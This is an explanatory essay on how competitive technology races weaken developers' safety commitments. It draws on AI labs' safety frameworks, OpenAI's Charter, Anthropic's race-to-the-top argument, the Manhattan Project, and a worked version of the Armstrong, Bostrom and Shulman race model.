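# How Competitive Technology Races Erode Safety Commitments

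## What a technology race is and what counts as a safety commitment

A technology race is a contest in which much of the reward goes to whoever develops a technology first. The contestants, called developers here, may be companies, laboratories or state projects. Economists have modelled such contests since the late 1970s, initially to study patents. Over the past decade or so, researchers have also studied how racing affects safety. Developers of powerful technologies often make public promises about safety at the outset, and critics argue that racing weakens those promises. Much of the recent material concerns artificial intelligence (AI), because several leading AI developers have published detailed safety promises and then publicly revised them.

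*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The panel put "competitive dynamics", meaning developers or states rushing out AI systems for strategic or economic advantage, among the five most severe risks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds new AI-specific safeguards. This figure mainly shows how worried the panel was, because the paper presents such estimates as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies, and its definition of catastrophe includes any loss above $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause.

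### What sets a race apart from ordinary competition

A technology race combines a large reward for coming first, uncertainty about rivals, and harm that falls partly on people outside the contest. This combination distinguishes it from ordinary competition, which often hurts the competitors and benefits outsiders. In a price war, for example, every seller would be better off if all of them stopped, but customers gain from the lower prices.

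The defining feature of a technology race is the reward for finishing ahead. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, assumes that each company values second place less than first and third less than second. The first company can patent its invention or keep it secret, lock in customers before rivals have a product, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. When states race, the prize may be security instead of revenue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid lagging behind a rival. This is conjecture about future officials, but it shows how large the reward could look to a government.

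The advantage of being first is easy to overstate. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its commercial mistakes and wait until regulations are clear. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these benefits often outweigh the advantages of being first, and they describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. A race may also be perpetual, with each developer trying only to stay ahead. In that case, the front developer has less reason to trade safety for speed when it has a wider lead over the next one. The pressure on a developer to race can therefore be strong one year and weak the next.

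Developers in a race also have to estimate how far their rivals have got and how careful they are being, because they cannot see inside each other's laboratories. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that developers struggle to judge even their own products. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Judging a rival's model from press releases is even harder, since they may be incomplete or exaggerated. A developer that overestimates its rivals' progress will rush when it doesn't need to.

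A car with faulty brakes also endangers pedestrians who never bought it, and its maker has too little reason to care about them unless the law supplies one. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) describes a similar problem in races, using the term "hazard externality" for the part of the danger created by a developer's speed that falls on others. Those others include its rivals, since in Gan's model a catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all of them have at stake. Gan keeps the hazard externality separate from the contest for the prize, which is useful because either can exist without the other. A factory with no competitors can still pollute a river, and two firms can race to market with a harmless toy. The trouble comes when a developer has both a prize to win and a danger that it can partly pass on.

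Even then, safety standards do not always fall. In a race to the bottom, each developer lowers its standards because others do. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible reason, according to Askell and colleagues, is that regulation, liability law and customers penalize them for failures, which keeps even the lowest standards at a level most people can accept. Some developers go further and claim that a developer competing at the front can raise its rivals' safety standards, which they call a race to the top. This claim has some commercial logic. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff and reduce the damage when something goes wrong. The effect of competition on innovation also varies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*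 (2026) cites economic work in which competition stimulates innovation under some conditions and discourages it under others.

### The main AI developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer is one whose models are among the most capable. In late 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All five signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with Nvidia, which makes the chips that most of them depend on. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a 2025 safety index that includes both alongside the American companies, and in which no company earned better than a D for its preparations against extreme risks. Many of these developers have a safety framework, a published policy linking dangerous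 capabilities to required safeguards. Typically, the developer names a capability in advance, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model comes close to having it, the developer must guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and restrict what users can do with the model.

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to write one. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Eleven of the twelve frameworks covered the security of model weights, nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows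 that Zhipu AI, the French developer Mistral and several others had signed at Seoul but not yet published a framework.

The frameworks differ in how strict they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, for example, that some developers contemplate deleting a model's weights if safeguards fail, while others contemplate only pausing. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of how well companies kept earlier voluntary promises, in which they did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting weights. Frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though developers set the thresholds that the framework must describe.

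### Unilateral, conditional and procedural commitments

A safety commitment is a public promise to take, or refrain from, some action in order to limit harm. A hope or a target does not qualify. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, marks the difference itself: the goals in its accompanying roadmap are "not hard commitments", only aims against which the company will grade its progress in public. The same document, in the version of July 2026, supplies an example of every main type of commitment:

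- Unilateral, holding whatever rivals do: Anthropic will maintain or improve its present protections against the use of its models to make already known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.
- Conditional, depending on what rivals do: if Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that can do the work of large research teams, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
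- Procedural, concerning how the developer decides and reports: about once a year Anthropic will pay an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

Unilateral, conditional and procedural commitments can fail in different ways. To abandon a unilateral commitment, a developer has to break or rewrite it, and outsiders have a fair chance of noticing. A conditional commitment can lapse without anyone breaking it. For example, Anthropic's duty to delay ends if a rival catches up. A developer can fully comply with a procedural commitment while the danger grows, because the yearly check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

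Conditional commitments need the closest reading because the condition can either weaken or strengthen them. A competitor-contingent clause lets a developer relax a commitment because of what rivals do. Under the clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning rests on marginal risk, the risk a product adds compared with a stated baseline, here a rival's product. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit references to this baseline in at least six of the thirteen frameworks they counted in October 2025. They also found it odd by the standards of other industries, since no airline could expect to persuade a regulator that it may cut safety measures because a competitor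 has killed more passengers. Other conditions strengthen a commitment, such as Anthropic's promise to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost.

Headlines are a poor guide to which type a promise belongs to. Many readers took Anthropic's earlier framework for a unilateral promise to pause when safeguards fell short. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that would have let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards, which made all of its commitments conditional in principle. The White House Accord is also easy to misread. The Axios reporter Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that it provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. These provisions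 make it a safety commitment, mostly a procedural one. But Gan observes that it carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so its signatories have promised nothing about pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance.

### From the first promise to the reworded one

The claim that races erode safety commitments is really several claims joined together. Laid out in order, they make a sequence of six steps:

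1. Ideals stated. A developer announces that it will put safety first and says what it will do, or refrain from doing, to that end.
2. Race joined. It decides that it has to build the technology at the front, often on the ground that someone less careful would otherwise get there.
3. Rivals answered. It begins to set its launches and schedules by what competitors release or announce.
4. Safety work squeezed. Testing and safety research get less time, money or computing power than the developer had planned for them.
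5. Objectors overruled. Employees, advisers or board members who ask for delay lose the argument, and some of them leave.
6. Promise reworded. The developer changes the written commitment to fit what it now does.

This is a hypothesis to be tested against cases, and a case may stop at any step. A developer might join a race and match its rivals' launches but still protect its testing time. It might overrule people who object but leave its promise in place. It might also reword a promise that was under no pressure, because the first draft was bad. Such cases matter as much as those that go through every step, which are the ones people remember and write about. Each link between steps also needs its own evidence. If a developer joined a race one year and cut its testing the next, that shows the order of events but not the cause.

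### When a race is the cause

A developer may loosen a commitment during a race for reasons other than the race. A change counts as race-driven if it passes three tests.

A change meets the rivalry test if the developer cites its rivals or if the timing of the change fits something they did. Requiring a citation would be too strict, because Williams and colleagues found no framework that openly gave fear of competitive disadvantage as a reason for relaxing safeguards, although safeguards take time and money. Relying on citation alone would also be too lenient, because blaming rivals is more flattering to a developer than admitting it wanted the revenue.

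A race counts as a cause of a decision if the developer would probably have decided differently without rivals. This counterfactual can't be observed, so the evidence has to come from internal records, testimony, or how the same developer behaved when it had a wide lead. Such evidence usually can't establish certainty, and a race that meets this test need not be the only cause.

Under the evidence test, a change counts as race-driven only if what was known about the danger had not become more reassuring. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and operate on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, and began treating it as a reason for further testing instead. Anthropic said that such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require the stricter safeguards after all. If that was right, the change fails the test and was not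 race-driven, even if rivals were close behind. But this was Anthropic's own assessment, and the test works best when outsiders can check such assessments.

This kind of learning is the most respectable rival explanation, and ordinary profit-seeking is another. A company with no competitors may still underspend on safety when its customers cannot judge the product and the harm falls on third parties. Askell and colleagues expect that a developer able to shut out later competitors would face less market pressure to be careful.

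Political pressure can have the same effect from outside. Basu summarized the terms of the White House Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and the American government's AI *Action Plan* describes what the country must do to succeed in "the global AI competition". This explanation overlaps with the racing one. If officials urge developers on because they fear another state, there is still a race, but it is between governments, so the tests have to be applied to governments.

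Lastly, the promise may have been badly designed. Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's older framework, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. A smaller defect was the interval between full assessments. Anthropic lengthened it from three months' worth of added improvements to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish a repair like this from a cut to safety work made under pressure.

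Several of these explanations can apply to a single decision. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). That passes the rivalry test outright. Anthropic's own announcement (2026) presented the new version as the result of two years of learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that a newspaper report blaming competitive pressure was oversimplified but "doesn't seem wrong". Public statements will not help much more, because the counterfactual test depends on what Anthropic would have done with no competitor close behind it.

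## How concern for safety becomes a reason to join the race

People who fear a technology sometimes decide to build it themselves. Fear of a German atomic bomb led scientists to start work on an American one. The founders of several leading AI developers thought that AI could be catastrophic, but they joined the race because they reasoned that somebody would build it anyway and that it had better be somebody careful.

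### The argument for competing

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The technology is coming, whether or not this developer builds it.
2. The outcome will be worse if a careless or hostile developer gets there first.
3. A developer has to be at the front to have much influence over the outcome.
4. Therefore a careful developer should compete at the front.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended a version of each premise. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Quartz, he described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months later, adds that a leading company can do more than a trailing one to raise its rivals'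 standards.

The claim that a technology is coming anyway may be true over a century but not over a decade. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable, because technologies develop where there is money and regulation can change where the money is. Even if a technology will arrive eventually, a new developer affects when, because it brings investment, researchers and publicity. Developers can also make the prediction come true if each cites the others as proof that nobody can stop.

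The premise about a worse developer needs more support than it usually gets. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors. This question is especially awkward for a developer that joined the race out of fear of losing control, because if nobody can control a system, it matters much less who builds it first.

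Legislators, outside evaluators and large customers all influence what developers do without building the technology themselves. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can still raise standards "to some extent" while trailing its competitors.

The argument's biggest weakness is its unstated premise that the new entrant will not make the race itself more dangerous. A developer with a wide lead has time it can spend on testing, and a new competitor close behind takes some of that time away. In some formal models of races, an additional competitor raises the danger even if nobody's intentions change.

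A careful developer may fail to reduce the risk of catastrophe if its entry makes a careless rival hurry. Suppose, hypothetically, that a careless developer working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful developer then enters with an even chance of finishing first, and would have only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if the competition hurries the careless developer so much that its own risk rises to 30%, the overall risk returns to 20% and the technology arrives sooner, even though the entrant is as careful as it promised to be.

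### The race against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-documented case of people acting on this argument. It is also a case that favours the argument, because few people would dispute that Hitler was the wrong person to have the bomb first.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project with the British team, had similar reasons. In a 1985 article quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he recalled that he had convinced himself the Allies needed the bomb only to threaten retaliation, and that he had never imagined using it, even against Germany.

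These scientists knew very little about their rival. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany and had assumed that German physicists were as clever and well informed as his own colleagues. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine but also self-serving, since it supported Compton's case for speeding up the American programme.

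At about the same time, just as American fear of a German bomb peaked, the Germans decided not to build one. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives three reasons: they expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war; they needed the materials and workers for other weapons; and the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

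Belfield concludes that the scientists' campaign mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, though that figure is a guess that can't be tested. Neither Germany, Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious programme during the war, and Belfield doubts that Congress would have paid for such an effort in peacetime, since it cost 0.4% of American national income in its peak year. The scientists had reason to worry, because, as Wellerstein says, the German and American programmes were in similar positions until 1942. But the case shows that even careful people who correctly judge how bad a rival would be can be wrong about whether it is racing. Belfield finds the same error in the American "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when intelligence agencies predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles and a later estimate found four.

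### Why the project outlived its first reason

Evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb arrived gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy in a German scientific publishing house, had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while definite possibilities remained. That February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was telling them that it *had been* in one. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time.

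None of this slowed the work. According to Wellerstein, Groves found the remaining uncertainty convenient, because even a remote chance of a German bomb could justify nearly anything. In any race against a hidden rival, failing to find a programme never quite proves that there isn't one, so a developer that demands complete certainty before slowing down will keep racing.

The purpose of the bomb was changing too. *"Always" the Target?* (Makhijani, 1995) describes the minutes of a May 1943 meeting where senior planners discussed where to use the first bomb. They favoured a Japanese fleet in the Pacific, partly because the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Makhijani admits that the evidence for such an early choice of target is fragmentary. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, was astonished to hear of the discussion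 five decades later. Groves had kept his scientists out of discussions about how the military would use their work, so they went on believing the bomb was for defence when their superiors may already have dropped that purpose.

The officials had their own reasons to continue. At times the project used more of the highest-priority supply ratings than all other wartime programmes combined, and members of Congress were asking what it was for. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". A War Department official joked that nobody would investigate the project if it succeeded, and that they would investigate nothing else if it failed. Officials therefore needed the bomb to affect the war, whichever enemy they were still fighting.

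Rotblat asked his colleagues why they stayed. In *Rotblat Account*, he wrote that their most common reason was wanting to find out whether the theory was right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these scientists together were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use what they made. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), he attributed the undiminished pace of the work largely to inertia.

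Inertia explains a good deal, but anyone who stayed to shorten the war with Japan had a further reason. A new rival had also appeared before the race with Germany was over. By Rotblat's account, Groves remarked at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies.

Rotblat left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve 1944. Wellerstein calls him the only scientist there to leave, but adds that a biographer has discussed other factors in the decision. The security service had compiled a file accusing him of spying. He disproved the accusation, but the service's chief still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. They were told that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his departure could not prompt anyone else to reconsider. Forty years later, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently another time.

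Other scientists objected from inside the project. In June 1945 seven members of its Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a report on the bomb's political consequences. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said that fear of a German bomb had been the compelling reason for building one so fast. It opposed a surprise attack on Japan and suggested demonstrating the bomb to the world's representatives in a desert or on a barren island. It also rejected the argument that taxpayers deserved a return on their money. The country had large stocks of poison gas that it did not use, the report said, and the public would understand that some weapons are only for extreme emergencies.

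The Franck Report predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union, helped by what its spies had learned from the Manhattan Project, tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The report advised anyone who thought the race inevitable to delay its start for as long as possible. The belief that a technology is coming anyway supports this advice at least as well as it supports the usual conclusion, which is to join the race.

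The report came too late to influence the main recommendation. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) dates that recommendation to 1 June, ten days earlier, when the committee advising on the bomb favoured using it as soon as possible and without warning. Szilard then tried a petition. His first version, which asked the President to rule out atomic attacks in the current phase of the war, drew 59 signatures in Chicago, according to the notes to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. He never submitted it. To widen support, he wrote a milder version that would allow an attack if Japan refused publicly stated terms of surrender.

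In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) wrote that Germany's defeat had "averted" the danger of an atomic attack on America, and that the country's lead brought with it "the obligation of restraint". Seventy people, including Szilard, signed the final text of 17 July. Meanwhile, Groves was asking Winston Churchill's science adviser how to combat Szilard and his colleagues, and the FBI was following Szilard (*The First Nuclear Protest*). Neither the report nor the petition changed the decision.

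Nobody had made a safety commitment about the atomic bomb that could later be broken. Many scientists understood the bomb to be a deterrent against Hitler, but no official had promised them, publicly or privately, that it would remain one. When the target changed, they had no written promise to appeal to. The founders of the leading AI developers, by contrast, did put some of their intentions in writing.

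### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Legg already thought the technology extremely dangerous, and in a 2011 interview he ranked it as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease. When Google bought the company in 2014, the press reported that the founders had insisted on an ethics board to oversee how Google used their work. Hassabis later said that Google had also agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence projects. These were private terms, which protect the public only as long as the people who negotiated them can enforce them. Outsiders could not read the contract and did not know who sat on the board, so they could not check whether Google kept to it.

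OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. Altman had made the case for it that May in an email to Musk, which came to light in a later lawsuit. He wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google by then owned DeepMind, whose founders worried about safety. Within five years of its founding, DeepMind had become part of the reason OpenAI's founders started a competitor.

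It happened again in 2021, when Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. By Amodei's account, they believed the risk from AI depended on the choices of the people building it. They reasoned that a company that built AI carefully, published its safety methods and argued for regulation could make everyone's AI safer, leaving the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. By September 2026, as Karpf points out, Anthropic was winning the commercial race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market.

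The founders may have been sincere, since people can worry about a technology and also want to be the ones who build it. But the same argument can be used to justify one new company after another, because each new group of worried people can see every existing developer as careless, including one founded by an earlier group of worried people. Nobody knows whether DeepMind would have been safer without competitors, or whether Google would have moved just as fast without OpenAI and Anthropic behind it, but each founding added a well-funded competitor at or near the front.

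### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's founders had a partial answer to this problem. The company's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, addresses the danger that the last stage of AI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. Under the Charter, if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

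OpenAI's promise was bold, and its logic was good. Someone who enters a race only to keep a careless developer from winning has no reason to keep racing against a careful one. Yet in late 2026 OpenAI was still competing hard, including against companies that describe themselves as safety-conscious. The wording of the promise explains much of this.

OpenAI judges whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and a company rarely thinks its competitors are more trustworthy than it is. OpenAI must also decide whether the rival is close to building AGI. The Charter suggests, as a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. Experts disagree widely about when AGI will arrive and how to recognise it, and OpenAI cannot see inside its rivals' laboratories. The rival must also be close before OpenAI is, so the promise does not apply whenever OpenAI believes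 it is level or ahead. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and names no outside judge.

Competition law is another obstacle. Felstead explains that cooperation between AI companies could attract the attention of American antitrust authorities, particularly if it limits output, divides up markets or involves sharing commercially sensitive information. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from trying to cooperate. OpenAI could presumably stop competing on its own, but assisting a rival requires an agreement with that rival, and antitrust lawyers worry about agreements between two leading companies that one of them will leave the market. Felstead proposes legislation and official guidance to allow cooperation on safety.

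The promise also gets harder to keep over time. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making it in 2018. Since then the company has taken on investors, customers and employees who all expect it to keep going, and it would have the most to lose by stopping when AGI looked nearest. The promise can also fail simply because nobody ever declares that its condition has been met.

### The race to the top

Amodei offers a different answer to the worry that new entrants make a race worse. He uses "race to the top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like pressure to spread them, not hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and detailed reports on risk help the public oversee the whole industry.

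Amodei's best example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. He sees similar effects with customers and the media.

In the invented example above, a careful entrant achieved nothing because competition made its careless rival more dangerous. If Amodei is right, the entrant's example could make the rival safer. Suppose it lowers the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The overall risk then halves, whichever of them finishes first. This makes the race to the top a stronger argument than the simple one for competing, in which a careful developer does good mainly by winning.

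The best evidence for the strategy is the spread of safety frameworks. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's. The frameworks then became a foundation for law in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic also campaigned for some of these laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the company helped to pass the California and New York acts and a similar one in Illinois, and that its peers have been coming round to positions it had held for years. He now wants laws to go beyond disclosure by requiring outside testing and letting the government block dangerous models. The strategy could matter most through legislation, because laws also bind developers who don't care about Anthropic's example.

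It is harder to say how much of this was Anthropic's doing. Some of the later frameworks may owe more to promises made at the Seoul summit than to imitation. Publishing a framework is also a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. And if companies follow the leader in raising standards, they may also follow it in lowering them. Williams and Freund worried that rivals would use Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its pause pledge as an excuse to weaken their own pledges.

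Mowshowitz accepts much of Amodei's account but objects to the strategy. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that to lead the race to the top, Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that this induces its rivals to run both races as well. He thinks this might be justified if the standards at the top were good enough to make superintelligence safe, but he considers Anthropic's "woefully inadequate". He adds that Anthropic doesn't need to be first, since Amodei admits a company can raise its rivals' standards from second place. He likes the recruitment story but has a small reservation: candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters.

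Amodei writes that being ahead makes the race to the top work better, but he concedes that it "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In Mowshowitz's reading of the same record, Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

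The disagreement depends mainly on how much extra influence a company gains by being first instead of a close second, and how much faster its rivals move as a result. Neither side has measured these. It also depends on how safe the best current practices are. Someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that careful engineering can make the risks very small will accept some acceleration in return for better engineering everywhere, while someone who thinks even the most careful developer is unprepared will prefer more time to prepare.

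Speed is also the hardest thing for a company to change in its industry by setting an example. A company can copy a rival's safety framework and recruit more easily because of it, but if it copies a rival's decision to slow down, it may lose customers to companies that didn't. Amodei's proposals reflect this difference. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but he asked for coordination across the industry, with help from governments, to limit the pace of AI progress.

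## Why each developer gains by spending less on safety

A developer that delays a launch for more testing bears all the losses from the delay but shares the benefit with everyone the product might have harmed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer also risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known attempt to work out how far this pressure lowers safety. Its short mathematical model was designed with AI in mind but fits any technology race, and many later models of AI races build on it.

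### Capability, safety and enmity

Several developers race to build a powerful technology, and only one can win. Each has a capability, c, which reflects its talent, money and equipment. Each also chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score wins.

The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its technology works as intended. If the winner chooses a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. The winner values success at 1 and disaster at 0.

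A loser also gets 0 if the winner causes a disaster. If the winner succeeds, the loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity" and measures how bad it is to lose to a rival. A developer with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which makes a rival's success 40% as bad as a disaster.

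### How the follower limits the leader's safety

Suppose every developer knows the others' capabilities. The leader wants to be as careful as possible, because greater safety improves its own chance of enjoying the prize. But if it is too careful, the second-place developer will overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues also consider the case where developers know less, which is often safer.

Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake by choosing a safety just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its expected reward is about s − Δ. If it stays behind instead, the leader wins, and the follower's expected reward is (1 − e)s. The leader can keep raising its safety until these two rewards are equal:

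s − Δ = (1 − e)s

Subtracting (1 − e)s from both sides and adding Δ gives es = Δ, so

s = Δ/e

If Δ is larger than e, the leader chooses full safety, because s cannot exceed 1. Armstrong and colleagues state and explain this result without writing out the equation.

For example, if the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the follower has 0.6, the lead is 0.2. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In the second case, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2 to overtake. Its expected reward would then be just under 0.2, slightly less than the 0.2 it can expect from staying behind (half of 0.4), so it has no reason to try.

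The developers could also reach this outcome through a series of small cuts, without working it out in advance or ever deciding to be reckless. Suppose that enmity is 1 and both begin with full safety, so that the leader's score is −0.2 and the follower's is −0.4. The follower cuts its safety to 0.79 and moves ahead with a score of −0.19. The leader responds by cutting its own safety to 0.98, for a score of −0.18. The follower then cuts to 0.77, and so on, until the follower has no precautions left to cut and the leader has a safety of 0.2.

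Both developers can end up worse off than if neither had cut safety. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader expects a reward of 0.4 from the race and the follower 0.2. If both took every precaution, the leader would get 1 and the follower 0.5. But the follower could then reduce its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader knows this, so it has to cut safety too. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating. They add that the developers could cut safety so far that even winning would be barely worthwhile.

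### Rivals, enmity and skill

The size of the lead varies from race to race, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk. If each developer's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, two developers' capabilities divide that range into three gaps of equal average size, so the average distance between the top two developers is 1/3. With five developers there are six gaps, and the average lead shrinks to 1/6. If enmity is 1, the winner's safety equals its lead, so the average risk of disaster is 2/3 with two developers and 5/6 with five.

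In this version of the model, more developers make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together, even though no developer is more reckless by nature. A new developer therefore adds a lot of danger if it lands just behind the leader, but none if it is far behind the leaders.

The paper's general formula lets capability range from 0 to a number μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 1, the least capable developer possible can tie with the most capable one by dropping every precaution while the other takes them all. When μ is 2, the most capable developer can take every precaution and still beat anyone in the bottom half of the range, however many corners they cut. For n developers, the average risk of disaster is

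1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

as long as μ is no larger than e. Beyond that point the formula needs an extra term, because some leaders are far enough ahead to reach full safety. In either case the risk depends only on the ratio of μ to e, so doubling the importance of skill reduces the danger exactly as much as halving the enmity:

| Developers | Average risk when μ = 1 and e = 1 | Average risk with enmity halved or μ doubled |
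|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% |

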